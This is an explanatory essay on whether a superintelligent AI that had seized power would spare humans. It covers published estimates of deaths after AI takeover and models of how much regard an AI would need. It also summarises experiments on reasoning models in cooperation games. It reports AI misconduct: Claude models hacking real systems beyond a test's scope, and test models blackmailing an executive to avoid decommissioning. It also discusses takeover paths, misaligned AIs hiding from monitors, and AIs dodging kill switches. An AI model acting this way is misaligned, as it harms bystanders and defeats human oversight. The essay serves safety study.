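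Habryka expects the idea of kindness to change as a mind learns more. Many people stopped caring what the gods wanted because they stopped believing in gods, and they didn't become any crueller. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "what a human wants" was a confused notion. Greenblatt takes this to imply that humans who thought for long enough would choose to let humanity die out, which he finds implausible.

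Soares is right that a vague wish to help could go badly wrong. But most people say they want to stay alive, choose to stay alive, and would still want to on reflection. Which of these standards an AI followed would therefore affect how good people's lives were more than whether they survived. The problem Soares describes would threaten survival mainly if the AI cared about something close to living people, such as happy human-like minds in general, and saw no loss in replacing one with another.

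### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the difficulty with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. These humans try to do what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. Because ants have no concept of disease, the humans never study it and can do nothing when an infection wipes out many colonies. In the second, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they cover the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters beside ant nests to spear them, and some ants get eaten first. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and couldn't understand it if somebody explained.

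Tighter rules prevent the farms but also much of the help. In one story, humans may only pass on information, so they can tell the ants where a predator is but can't explain a fungus. In another, they may act, but only in ways ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except alter an ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to see other planets, even if it meant living in slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would enjoy travelling at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question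 has an answer, since ants that understood physics would have to be very different creatures.

He suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. This supports Soares's view that there are many ways to serve a weaker creature's preferences, most of which disappoint it, but gives less support to the prediction that people would die. Humans endanger the ants only in the story about the farms. Elsewhere colonies die because humans do too little, and in the sixth memoir the ants are safer than any species has ever been. Leaving a creature alive takes far less understanding than giving it the best possible future, and people, unlike ants, can tell an AI that they don't want to die.

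### Greenblatt's guesses

Greenblatt gives rough estimates of this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the figures are personal guesses. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power.

He thinks keeping people alive would slow the AIs' industrial growth by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. For comparison, a month is about one 120-billionth of ten billion years.

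The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources are not very attractive. An AI with only a tiny motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take around a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection.

He reaches his estimate roughly as follows.

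1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a sufficient motive exists.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which would overcome most obstacles. The AIs might also not want to grow quickly. After allowing for both, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.
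4. AIs might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. This adds about a 4% chance of extinction.
5. The takeover itself might involve mass killing, because that made it more likely to succeed. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover kills a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Putting these together, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

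The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little about humans. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% in the second step lowers the chance of a sufficient motive from about 70% to 12%. The reader argued that developers who managed to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Christiano answers this kind of argument by saying that evolution wasn't trying to make humans kind to other species, but they became somewhat kind anyway.

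### Impatience and races

Greenblatt's estimate of how little an AI would lose by sparing humans holds only if the AI is patient. Suppose an AI cares half as much about anything that happens a year later. A month's delay would then reduce the value of everything it hoped to achieve by about 6%, far more than an AI would accept if it were willing to give up only a millionth of its resources to spare humans. He points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of the reward might come too late for it to care, and that it might be more willing to accept a deal from people.

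Competition can make even patient AIs lose a lot by delaying. If several are racing for the same resources and each one's industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with half as much industry as its rivals. A tiny regard for humans would then not be enough to make any of them spare people, even if they all had some. If they agreed to wait together, each would lose less by waiting. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry made Earth uninhabitable.

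An AI that prefers to spare humans might also never get around to doing so. People and organisations are very bad at acting on small, easy tasks that have nothing to do with their main work. Someone might sincerely prefer that a spider in the garage survive and still not move it before the builders arrive. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI planning a huge industrial project.

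### What it would take to keep people as well off as before

Greenblatt's estimates concern survival. Mohseni sets a higher standard, that people end up better off than they were before AI. In his model, an AI and humanity divide one unit of resources, and the AI gives human wellbeing a weight of α and output toward its own goal a weight of 1 − α. An AI with α = 0 has no regard for people, and one with α = 1 cares only about their wellbeing.

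Suppose the AI no longer needs people and they can't do it any damage.

1. Giving people the share x_h, which restores their old standard of living, costs the AI κx_h of its goal output, where κ is its capability.
2. In return it gets human wellbeing of b_H, people's level before AI.
3. It prefers this to giving them nothing only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h.
4. Rearranging, α must be greater than κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

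Giving people a larger share wouldn't make the deal better for the AI, because each extra bit of resources does them less good. The bound therefore holds for any deal that leaves people better off than before, however the two sides bargain.

With x_h = 0.1 and b_H = 0.632, as in the earlier examples, the requirement rises quickly. The last column shows what happens if the share people need falls as fast as capability rises.

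| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum regard if people always need 10% | Minimum regard if they need 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These are minimums, and an AI with a lot of bargaining power needs somewhat more regard. For example, at κ = 10, an AI with α = 0.65 would rather give people 10% of the resources than nothing, but it would prefer to give them about 6%. That would leave their wellbeing at 0.46, instead of the 0.63 they would have with 10%. If the AI can impose the division it likes best, people end up better off than they were only if α is above 0.73.

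An AI might also care about something that only partly tracks human wellbeing, such as how satisfied people say they are. Mohseni uses ψ for how closely this substitute tracks wellbeing, from 0 to 1. An AI with regard α then behaves as if its regard were αψ / (1 − α + αψ). With α = 0.95 and ψ = 0.1, this is only 0.66. Caring in the wrong way, which is Soares's worry, would therefore leave an AI that seemed to care enough about people at κ = 100 well short of the regard needed.

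People may also want to be able to correct the AI. In a version of the model where they give this a weight of c, the AI will let them only if its regard for them is at least ρg / (ρg + c). Here ρ is the chance that people would use full control to correct it, and g is how much of its goal it expects to achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The required regard rises with ρ. With c = 0.2 and g = 1, it is 0.71 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.82 if ρ is 0.9. The requirement doesn't rise with capability, and it applies even to an AI whose goal needs few resources.

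### How a trillionth and 0.99 can both be right

Christiano's trillionth is a share of the AI's resources, while Mohseni's 0.99 is a weight whose size depends on the units. If we count the output of the most capable AI in the table in thousands, κ becomes 1 instead of 1,000, and the AI's minimum regard drops from 0.99 to 0.14, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Mohseni claims that for any fixed choice of units, the minimum regard approaches 1 as capability grows. He bases this on the premise that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people.

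Whether that premise holds depends on how the AI becomes more capable. Suppose its output grows tenfold because it has spread to other planets and has ten times as much energy and material. People then need only a tenth of the share of resources they needed before. The AI gives up the same amount of output as before by leaving them that share, so the minimum regard stays at 0.61. But if its output grows tenfold because it gets ten times as much from each acre, it gives up ten times as much by leaving people their farmland, and the minimum regard rises to 0.94. Mohseni accepts that human productivity could rise fast enough to keep the minimum down, but he doubts that it would do so forever.

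Keeping people alive also takes fewer resources than giving them a good standard of living. Suppose that staying alive is worth 0.3 on Mohseni's scale of wellbeing and takes a billionth of the AI's resources. At κ = 1,000, an AI would spare people if α were above about 0.000003. The same AI would not give them a tenth of all resources, so people could survive because of its regard and still lose nearly everything they had.

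An AI that hasn't yet left Earth is closer to Mohseni's case than to Christiano's. Farms cover more than a third of Earth's land, so an AI that left people theirs would give up a large part of what it could use at that point. A patient AI might see this as a brief delay before it had whole planets to work with, but an impatient one would see it as a large sacrifice.

Even a patient AI might not spare humans if it gave them only a trillionth of its regard. Christiano thinks that at around a billionth, people might not have to die at all, but that at a trillionth, it matters much more whether survival means living on Earth or existing as a stored copy of one's brain. How much a trillionth provides depends on the size of the total. A trillionth of the Sun's light is about 1/450 of what reaches Earth, but a trillionth of the light from a hundred billion such stars would be over 200 million times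 what reaches Earth.

### Rewards from elsewhere

An AI with no regard for people might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so, and Greenblatt's 85% includes this possibility. For example, it might meet aliens who cared about weak species and would reward it for having kept humans alive. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions a bleaker version, in which an AI stores people and sells them to aliens a billion years later. Some philosophers and AI researchers also take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same.

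An AI might also suspect that something stronger was watching it, for example because its world was a simulation built to test how it treats the weak. It could then spare people as a precaution, and would give up almost nothing by doing so.

Greenblatt thinks only a tiny fraction of such outsiders would need to care, but they might have better uses for their resources than rescuing one particular species. Habryka noted that humans could offer something in an acausal trade only if they had some chance of keeping control of their future. Outsiders could also make things worse, because if one were willing to reward an AI for protecting people, that outsider's enemy might be willing to reward it for threatening them.

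### Whether regard would last

An AI with enough regard to spare humans might lose out to others with less. In Mohseni's model of competition, versions of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version leaves people a share x_a, and a misaligned version leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned versions spread if the fraction they expect to lose, σq, is less than the share x_a that aligned versions give up.

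Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40% of what each of those has, misaligned AIs lose 20% on average, which is more than aligned AIs give up, so they die out. If the AIs become better at hiding and monitors catch only a fifth, they lose 8% on average and spread. Mohseni also counts a developer retiring a model, or customers abandoning it, as a loss of this kind, so selection among AIs may look more like dog breeding than natural selection in the wild.

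If aligned AIs monitor the others, detection gets worse as the aligned share of the population shrinks. With the same numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

Tiny amounts of regard are much harder for selection to eliminate, as Christiano argued. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, penalizing AIs that don't spare them by just over a billionth on average is enough to protect those that do. Even with no penalty, a completely indifferent rival would need about 700 million rounds of growth to double its size relative to the kind AI. An AI that cared about the distant future could also compete as ruthlessly as its rivals for a while and be kind later, though that wouldn't help people who died in the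 meantime. Selection is a much bigger danger in an all-out race, because sparing people might then take a large part of an AI's resources.

When there are many AIs, one that cares about people may not be enough to keep them as well off as before. If two AIs both care about people, whatever one gives also satisfies the other, so the one that cares less gives nothing until the one that cares more has given everything. The less caring AI keeps its resources and grows, while the generous one falls behind. In Mohseni's model, people eventually drop to their old standard of living or below if any AI with resources cares too little about them, even if another cares a lot.

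### What today's AIs show

Nobody has a test that could detect whether an AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people, but there is evidence about how much some models consider bystanders who are in the way of a task. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off.

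Claude models had also broken into real computer systems in three other incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

That willingness looks more like disregard than hostility. It suggests that in some situations these models give less weight to strangers than to finishing an exercise. But it doesn't rule out the tiny regard Christiano has in mind, because holding back might have meant giving up the whole task rather than a billionth of it. The tests also don't show what a model would do if it had far more power and no instructions.

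Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour across most situations. It also said this could be wrong, for example if models recognised tests more often than the company believed, or if their abilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access to information than the company described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

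As AIs become better able to take control, more will depend on whether they have any regard for people. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if Earth became uninhabitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, humans would no longer decide their own future.

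In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from that month, Christiano said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His argument about kindness was never a reason to take the risk. If we combine those even odds with his earlier guess that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing billions, the chance of that happening within three years is about one in four, though he made the two guesses years apart.

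## How reactive and deliberative decisions change the outcome

An AI might leave people unharmed because it weighs their interests whenever it acts, or only because training gave it a habit of not harming them. We might not be able to tell which is true until the habit stopped being useful to the AI. How the weaker side makes decisions also matters. A bee that stings a bear and a town that sues a polluter are both fighting back, but the town can also negotiate by offering to drop the case.

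### Rules and plans

The simplest reactive agents follow rules that pair a condition with an action. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees, and a basic robot vacuum cleaner changes direction when it bumps into something. Neither has to predict what its action will lead to.

A deliberative agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, and a way to compare those results. In situation s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

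Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P is the probability that the action leads to outcome s′ and V is how much the agent values that outcome. For example, suppose a driver can cross a bridge in 20 minutes, with a one in four chance of an hour's delay, or take a detour that always lasts 30 minutes. The bridge takes 35 minutes on average, so she takes the detour. A driver who always crosses the bridge out of habit doesn't make this comparison.

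Deliberation is slow because an agent with ten options at every step has a million possible plans if it looks six steps ahead. Following a rule takes a single lookup. Most real agents therefore mix the two. Programs that play Go use a neural network to suggest promising moves, then search through what might follow from each. Psychologists similarly distinguish fast habits from slow reasoning. With practice, a driver no longer has to think about every gear change.

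One way to identify a habit is to make the reward unappealing and see whether the behaviour stops. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the sugar by pairing it with a drug that made them sick. Afterwards, rats with little training pressed the lever much less, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing it.

An ordinary language model starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps. Reasoning models are closer to deliberative decision-makers, but the written steps don't always show how a model reached its decision. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that seems reactive may therefore have compared several options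 internally.

### Steering a creature that only reacts

The digger wasp is a famous example of fixed behaviour, though her behaviour isn't completely fixed. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, and then pulls it in. The nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while she was checking. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre repeated this about forty times with the same result. Wasps from another colony stopped checking after two or three attempts, which popular accounts often leave out.

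An exaggerated trigger, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, can provoke a stronger response than the natural one. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own, and male Australian jewel beetles have tried to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and bumpy like an enormous female. The bottles attracted beetles by accident, but a far more capable agent could look for such triggers deliberately, and it would need to find each one only once.

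A purely reactive creature also can't make a deal. An ant colony would have to connect tomorrow's honey with today's behaviour to accept honey in return for staying out of a kitchen. Grace thinks the inability to do this is part of why people don't trade with ants. People could train the ants to go somewhere else by leaving honey there, but the ants couldn't check what they were getting. Pest controllers exploit this with bait that mixes sugar with a slow poison, which worker ants carry home and feed to the colony.

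The one advantage of reacting is that nobody can talk a reactive creature out of retaliating. A honeybee will sting a mammal even though doing so usually kills her. Suppose an AI would gain 10 by taking a valley, and people could respond with sabotage that would harm the AI by 15 and themselves by 5. Sabotage wouldn't get the valley back, so people who care only about what happens next would do nothing, and an AI that expected this would take the valley. It would leave the valley alone if it knew that people would be angry enough to retaliate anyway.

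### What deliberation gives the weaker side

People who can plan have other ways to make a threat credible. They can sign a treaty, put somebody with a reputation for stubbornness in charge of the response, or build a system that retaliates automatically. They can also make promises, and set conditions on both promises and threats, so that the AI gains something by behaving well.

Deliberation also helps people notice manipulation. An engineer who gets an urgent request to skip the usual safety check might wonder why and warn her colleagues. Discovering one trick can then protect a whole industry. Bees can't recognize smoke as a trick and warn each other, so beekeepers have been able to use it on them for thousands of years.

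But deliberation also makes people riskier for an AI to leave alone. A swimmer can avoid jellyfish partly because they don't plan to be where she is going. People might hide their preparations and attack when an AI least expected it, which gives the AI more reason to disarm them. An AI can also blackmail people or persuade them with false arguments, neither of which would work on a jellyfish. A false argument works only on someone who can follow it, and the debaters and chatbots in the persuasion experiments could rely on their audience to do so.

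People don't always deliberate. A con artist who tells a widow that thieves will empty her account within ten minutes is trying to stop her from thinking. An AI that could predict when people were tired or frightened could make its requests at those times.

A good defence against manipulation is to decide on a rule beforehand and then follow it without reconsidering. Many companies tell staff never to give anyone a password over the phone, however convincing the reason sounds. The rule was thought through in advance, and it works because the person answering the phone doesn't have to evaluate the caller's reasons. Someone facing a much better reasoner may do better with such a rule than by judging each argument on its merits. The drawback is that they will also refuse requests made in a real emergency.

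### Could people ever look like ants?

People who worry about superintelligence often say that humans would be to it as ants are to humans. One objection is that humans, unlike ants, are universal learners, because a person can learn to carry out any step-by-step procedure, using pen and paper if it is too long to remember. On this view, an AI could be faster and have a much better memory, but it couldn't understand anything that people could never understand.

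The argument borrows from the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether every opening bracket in an arbitrarily long text has a closing one, because it eventually runs out of memory to keep count. With suitable rules and unlimited paper, it could do this and every other calculation that any computer can do. A supercomputer is faster than this machine but can't solve a wider range of problems.

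One reply is that an ant's brain might also be able to run any program, given enough extra memory. But nobody can teach an ant to use its brain that way, whereas most children can learn long division. Teachability also varies among people. Many adults try to learn calculus and fail, and it is hard to say how able a person has to be to count as a universal learner. If that threshold is blurry, a mind could be further past it than any human is.

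A chimpanzee that compared itself with ants might also have concluded that its species had crossed the last important line, and we may be no better at noticing what we lack. Defenders of the argument can point out that mathematicians, unlike chimpanzees, have a precise account of universal computation, but that account assumes unlimited time and memory. A person doing one step a second would need about 32,000 years to finish a trillion-step calculation that an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Even then, she might not understand the result, just as someone could work through a chess program by hand without knowing why it sacrificed its bishop.

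The universal-learner argument is a much better reason to think people could make deals with a superintelligence than to think they could compete with one. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works, but not in time to save his castle during a siege. To make a deal, people only have to understand its terms and check whether the AI has kept them, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying. People could see whether an AI had stayed away from a reservoir without knowing why it wanted the water. They would find it much harder to check that it had no hidden copies of itself.

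People would therefore be very different from ants as bargaining partners, though they could still resemble ants in how little they had to offer or how little damage they could do.

### A large difference in speed

Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. If the person takes an hour to answer a question, the AI has time for the equivalent of about six weeks of thought. If it thinks a million times as fast, that hour is equivalent to 114 years, and people might seem barely to move, more like trees than ants.

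People can still trade with an AI that makes decisions much faster than they do. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company did a great deal of business between London and Calcutta, even though a letter often took about half a year to arrive. An AI could do other work while it waited for an answer. It would be less willing to negotiate over many rounds, so people would probably do better with a few simple, long-lasting agreements.

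Speed is a bigger problem when people have to enforce an agreement. Suppose they need D days to notice that an AI has broken it and R days to respond, while the AI needs T days to make itself safe from their response. Their threat matters only if

D + R < T.

If people take a week to notice and three days to act, they can respond in time to an AI that needs 60 days, but not to one that needs five. Faster thinking shortens T, the time the AI needs, only when thinking causes the delay. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, and a chip takes months to make, even in a brilliantly designed factory. An attack inside a computer network has few such physical limits, so a large speed advantage could cancel most of the benefit of human deliberation there.

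People could respond faster by automating part of their defence, for example with a switch that cuts an AI's power when it sends data outside a permitted network. But the switch is a reactive agent, so the AI might learn to avoid setting it off, or set it off when a power cut would hurt people most. People could also rely on other AIs that think as fast as the one they want to control. This would solve the speed problem, but people would have to trust those AIs.

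### When a habit of kindness stops paying

A stronger agent that acts from habit may keep treating weaker ones well after it stops benefiting from doing so. For example, people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Likewise, an AI that was rewarded in training for being careful around people might stay careful after they had lost the power to punish it.

Such a habit works only when something cues it. Baby seals, with their round faces and large eyes, have inspired far more protest than cod have. An AI might be considerate to a user who talks to it but not to a stranger whose water supply it is using. Kindness could also have a supernormal stimulus. If signs of gratitude triggered an AI's helpfulness, simulated people who thanked it all day might trigger it more strongly than real people do, just as the oystercatcher responds more strongly to the giant egg than to its own. This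 is another way an AI might come to prefer a substitute for living people, as Soares worries.

Deliberation can make an agent behave worse or better than it would from habit. Suppose an AI runs a factory and has learned a rule to stop its machines when anyone comes within five metres, and following the rule reduces its output by 3%. If it cares only about output, it will drop the rule as soon as it works out that nobody can fine it. If it wants people to be safe, it will keep the rule and may also notice that fumes are harming a village two kilometres away, which the rule doesn't cover.

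A deliberative AI with no regard for people might also see reasons for restraint. Wiping people out is irreversible, so an AI that is unsure whether it will need them later might wait. It might want other agents to see that it keeps its promises. But these reasons disappear if the AI becomes certain that it doesn't need people and that no other agent is watching. A reactive AI that leaves people alone out of habit might continue to do so even then.

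### Do people give more when they don't stop to think?

Experiments on whether people are kinder when they react or when they reflect often use a public goods game. In one version, four players each get 100 points and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 200. If one player keeps her 100 while the other three put in everything, she ends up with 250 and they get 150 each. A player gets back only half a point for each point she puts in, so she always earns more by keeping her points.

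In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people who decided faster contributed more. They then told some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. In the version that other researchers later repeated, those who had to hurry contributed 15 percentage points more than those who had to wait. Rand, Greene and Nowak suggested that people cooperate by intuition, because cooperating usually benefits them in everyday life, and become more selfish when they think about the particular game.

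The result has not replicated well. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined new runs of that experiment from 21 laboratories. On average, people told to hurry contributed 0.4 points less than people told to wait, which is effectively no difference.

The original analysis had left out anyone who missed the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they found a gap of 10 points. But about two thirds of the people told to hurry had taken too long, while almost everyone told to wait had waited. Leaving out the slow ones therefore meant comparing people who are naturally quick to decide with people of every kind. Quick deciders may be more generous or understand the game less well, so the experiments give little reason to think that hurrying people makes them kinder.

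### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Researchers can compare much the same AI model with and without explicit reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game in which it could contribute either everything or nothing. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

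GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps itself. In one five-step trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A model that includes self-interest in its own instructions is likely to reach a selfish answer, so the drop may partly reflect how GPT-4o interpreted the exercise.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with versions designed to reason. The models played the public goods game and a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the split.

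| Model (reasoning version) | Contributed to the pot, without → with reasoning | Average share given to a powerless partner, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (o1) | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Thinking) | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1) | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The dictator game is the closest of these to a world in which people have no leverage, since the weaker player can't refuse, retaliate or offer anything. Reasoning made every model less generous, but even the least generous model gave away more than a quarter of the money on average. A player who cared only about her own money would give nothing. The money was imaginary, however, so the models gave up nothing they could use.

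Reasoning also made some models less willing to enforce fairness at their own expense. When one player treated another unfairly, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 59 for o1. The people who saw no point in sabotage once the valley was gone made a similar choice. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished such offenders slightly more often than its ordinary one.

Groups that reasoned selfishly earned less over many rounds. In groups of four that played ten rounds, players earned an average of 3,932 points when all four were GPT-4o and 740 when all four were o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions. GPT-4o then cooperated less and less, and in groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%.

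Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would do better if they could reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose a group with or without rewards and punishments, and got 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A player could spend one token to give another player one token or take three away.

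The open model Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier, similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its stated reason was often that keeping everything would maximise its own payoff.

But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. The average contribution from OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest level of reasoning effort to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings fell as effort increased, probably because it also relied more on punishment. At the highest level, players earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that level only once, so the result could be a fluke.

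The researchers also sorted the reasons that models gave for their choices. Models whose cooperation collapsed were much more likely to mention the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. This may be because a public goods game looks like an economics exercise, where the textbook answer is to contribute nothing. A model trained to find correct answers could give that answer without being selfish in other situations. All of these models are also older and much weaker than those of late 2026.

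### Reasoning that makes a model more honest

A more recent paper, *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on honesty. The researchers gave models realistic moral dilemmas in which telling the truth had downsides of varying severity. Reasoning consistently made the models more honest, across different sizes and several model families. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

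The arguments in the model's reasoning may not have made the difference, because they were often a poor predictor of its final answer. Yuan and colleagues found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. A model was more likely to abandon a deceptive answer when the researchers reworded the question, asked for another answer or added noise to the model's internal activity. They suggest that reasoning may disturb an answer in a similar way, so that the model tends to end up at its more stable, honest default.

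This could also explain some of the selfishness in the games. If the stable answer to a moral dilemma is honesty and the stable answer to an economics exercise is to keep the money, more reasoning would push a model toward that answer in each case. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if the explanation is right, reasoning will make a model kind only where training has already made kindness the default, and it could make a model with deceptive defaults more deceptive.

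### Training with reasons

Some of the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests deliberated first. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns that an executive called Kyle plans to decommission it, and it has information about Kyle's affair. The model reasons that it can't serve those interests if it is shut down. It admits that blackmail is ethically doubtful but decides that the stakes are high enough. Its reasoning is a small-scale version of the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive.

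After training on examples of ethical advice, a model in the same situation also compared its options, including blackmailing Kyle, telling his superiors about the affair and raising legitimate concerns about the timing. It chose to comply because the company had the right to change its plans. The model deliberated no less than before the training, but it also weighed honesty, privacy and legitimate authority alongside its assigned goal.

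Examples of an AI resisting temptation worked much better when the AI also explained its values. With enough of these examples, the rate of misbehaviour fell to about 1%. Training on the ethical advice worked as well with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

An AI that learns only from cases might pick up a habit triggered by a particular kind of situation. If it learns why an action is wrong, it may recognise the same wrong in a new situation. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. An AI had revised each piece of advice to fit *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this revision and 19% without it, but the revision may have improved the advice in many ways besides giving better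 reasons. These reasons were also explanations written for the user, since the researchers had turned off the models' private reasoning in this training data.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, that described a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The improvement from documents about Claude's principles also lasted through a later round of training by trial and error. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last through training that rewarded ruthlessness.

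A model can also learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Alignment training has had mixed results. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, writes that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But when OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, their scores improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for the newer models, which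 also had less room to improve.

A far more capable AI would eventually be in a situation where people actually couldn't stop it, which no training can fully reproduce. A habit might fail there because nothing triggered it, and a principle might fail because the AI found an argument for an exception. Kutasov and colleagues have seen no evidence that their methods work less well on more capable models, but they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

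## What a more capable agent owes to weaker ones, and whether it would act on it

An AI looking for a moral argument for harming people could quote some respected philosophers. In some theories, what a strong agent owes a weaker one depends on the weaker one's leverage, while in others it depends on traits such as whether the weaker one can suffer or follow an argument. Whether an AI would act on any of these theories is a separate question.

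### Justice between rough equals

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Nobody is safe alone, so each person has a reason to give up the freedom to attack others if the others do the same. Hobbes called this mutual transfer of rights a contract. He thought that promises bind people only because they fear the consequences of breaking them, and that nothing is unjust unless a common power, such as a government, enforces the rules.

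An AI that people couldn't threaten would have no reason to make such a contract, since Hobbes thought people give up a right only to get something good for themselves, and the AI would get nothing. It would therefore do people no injustice by taking what they had. They could also justly fight back, because Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who threatens their life.

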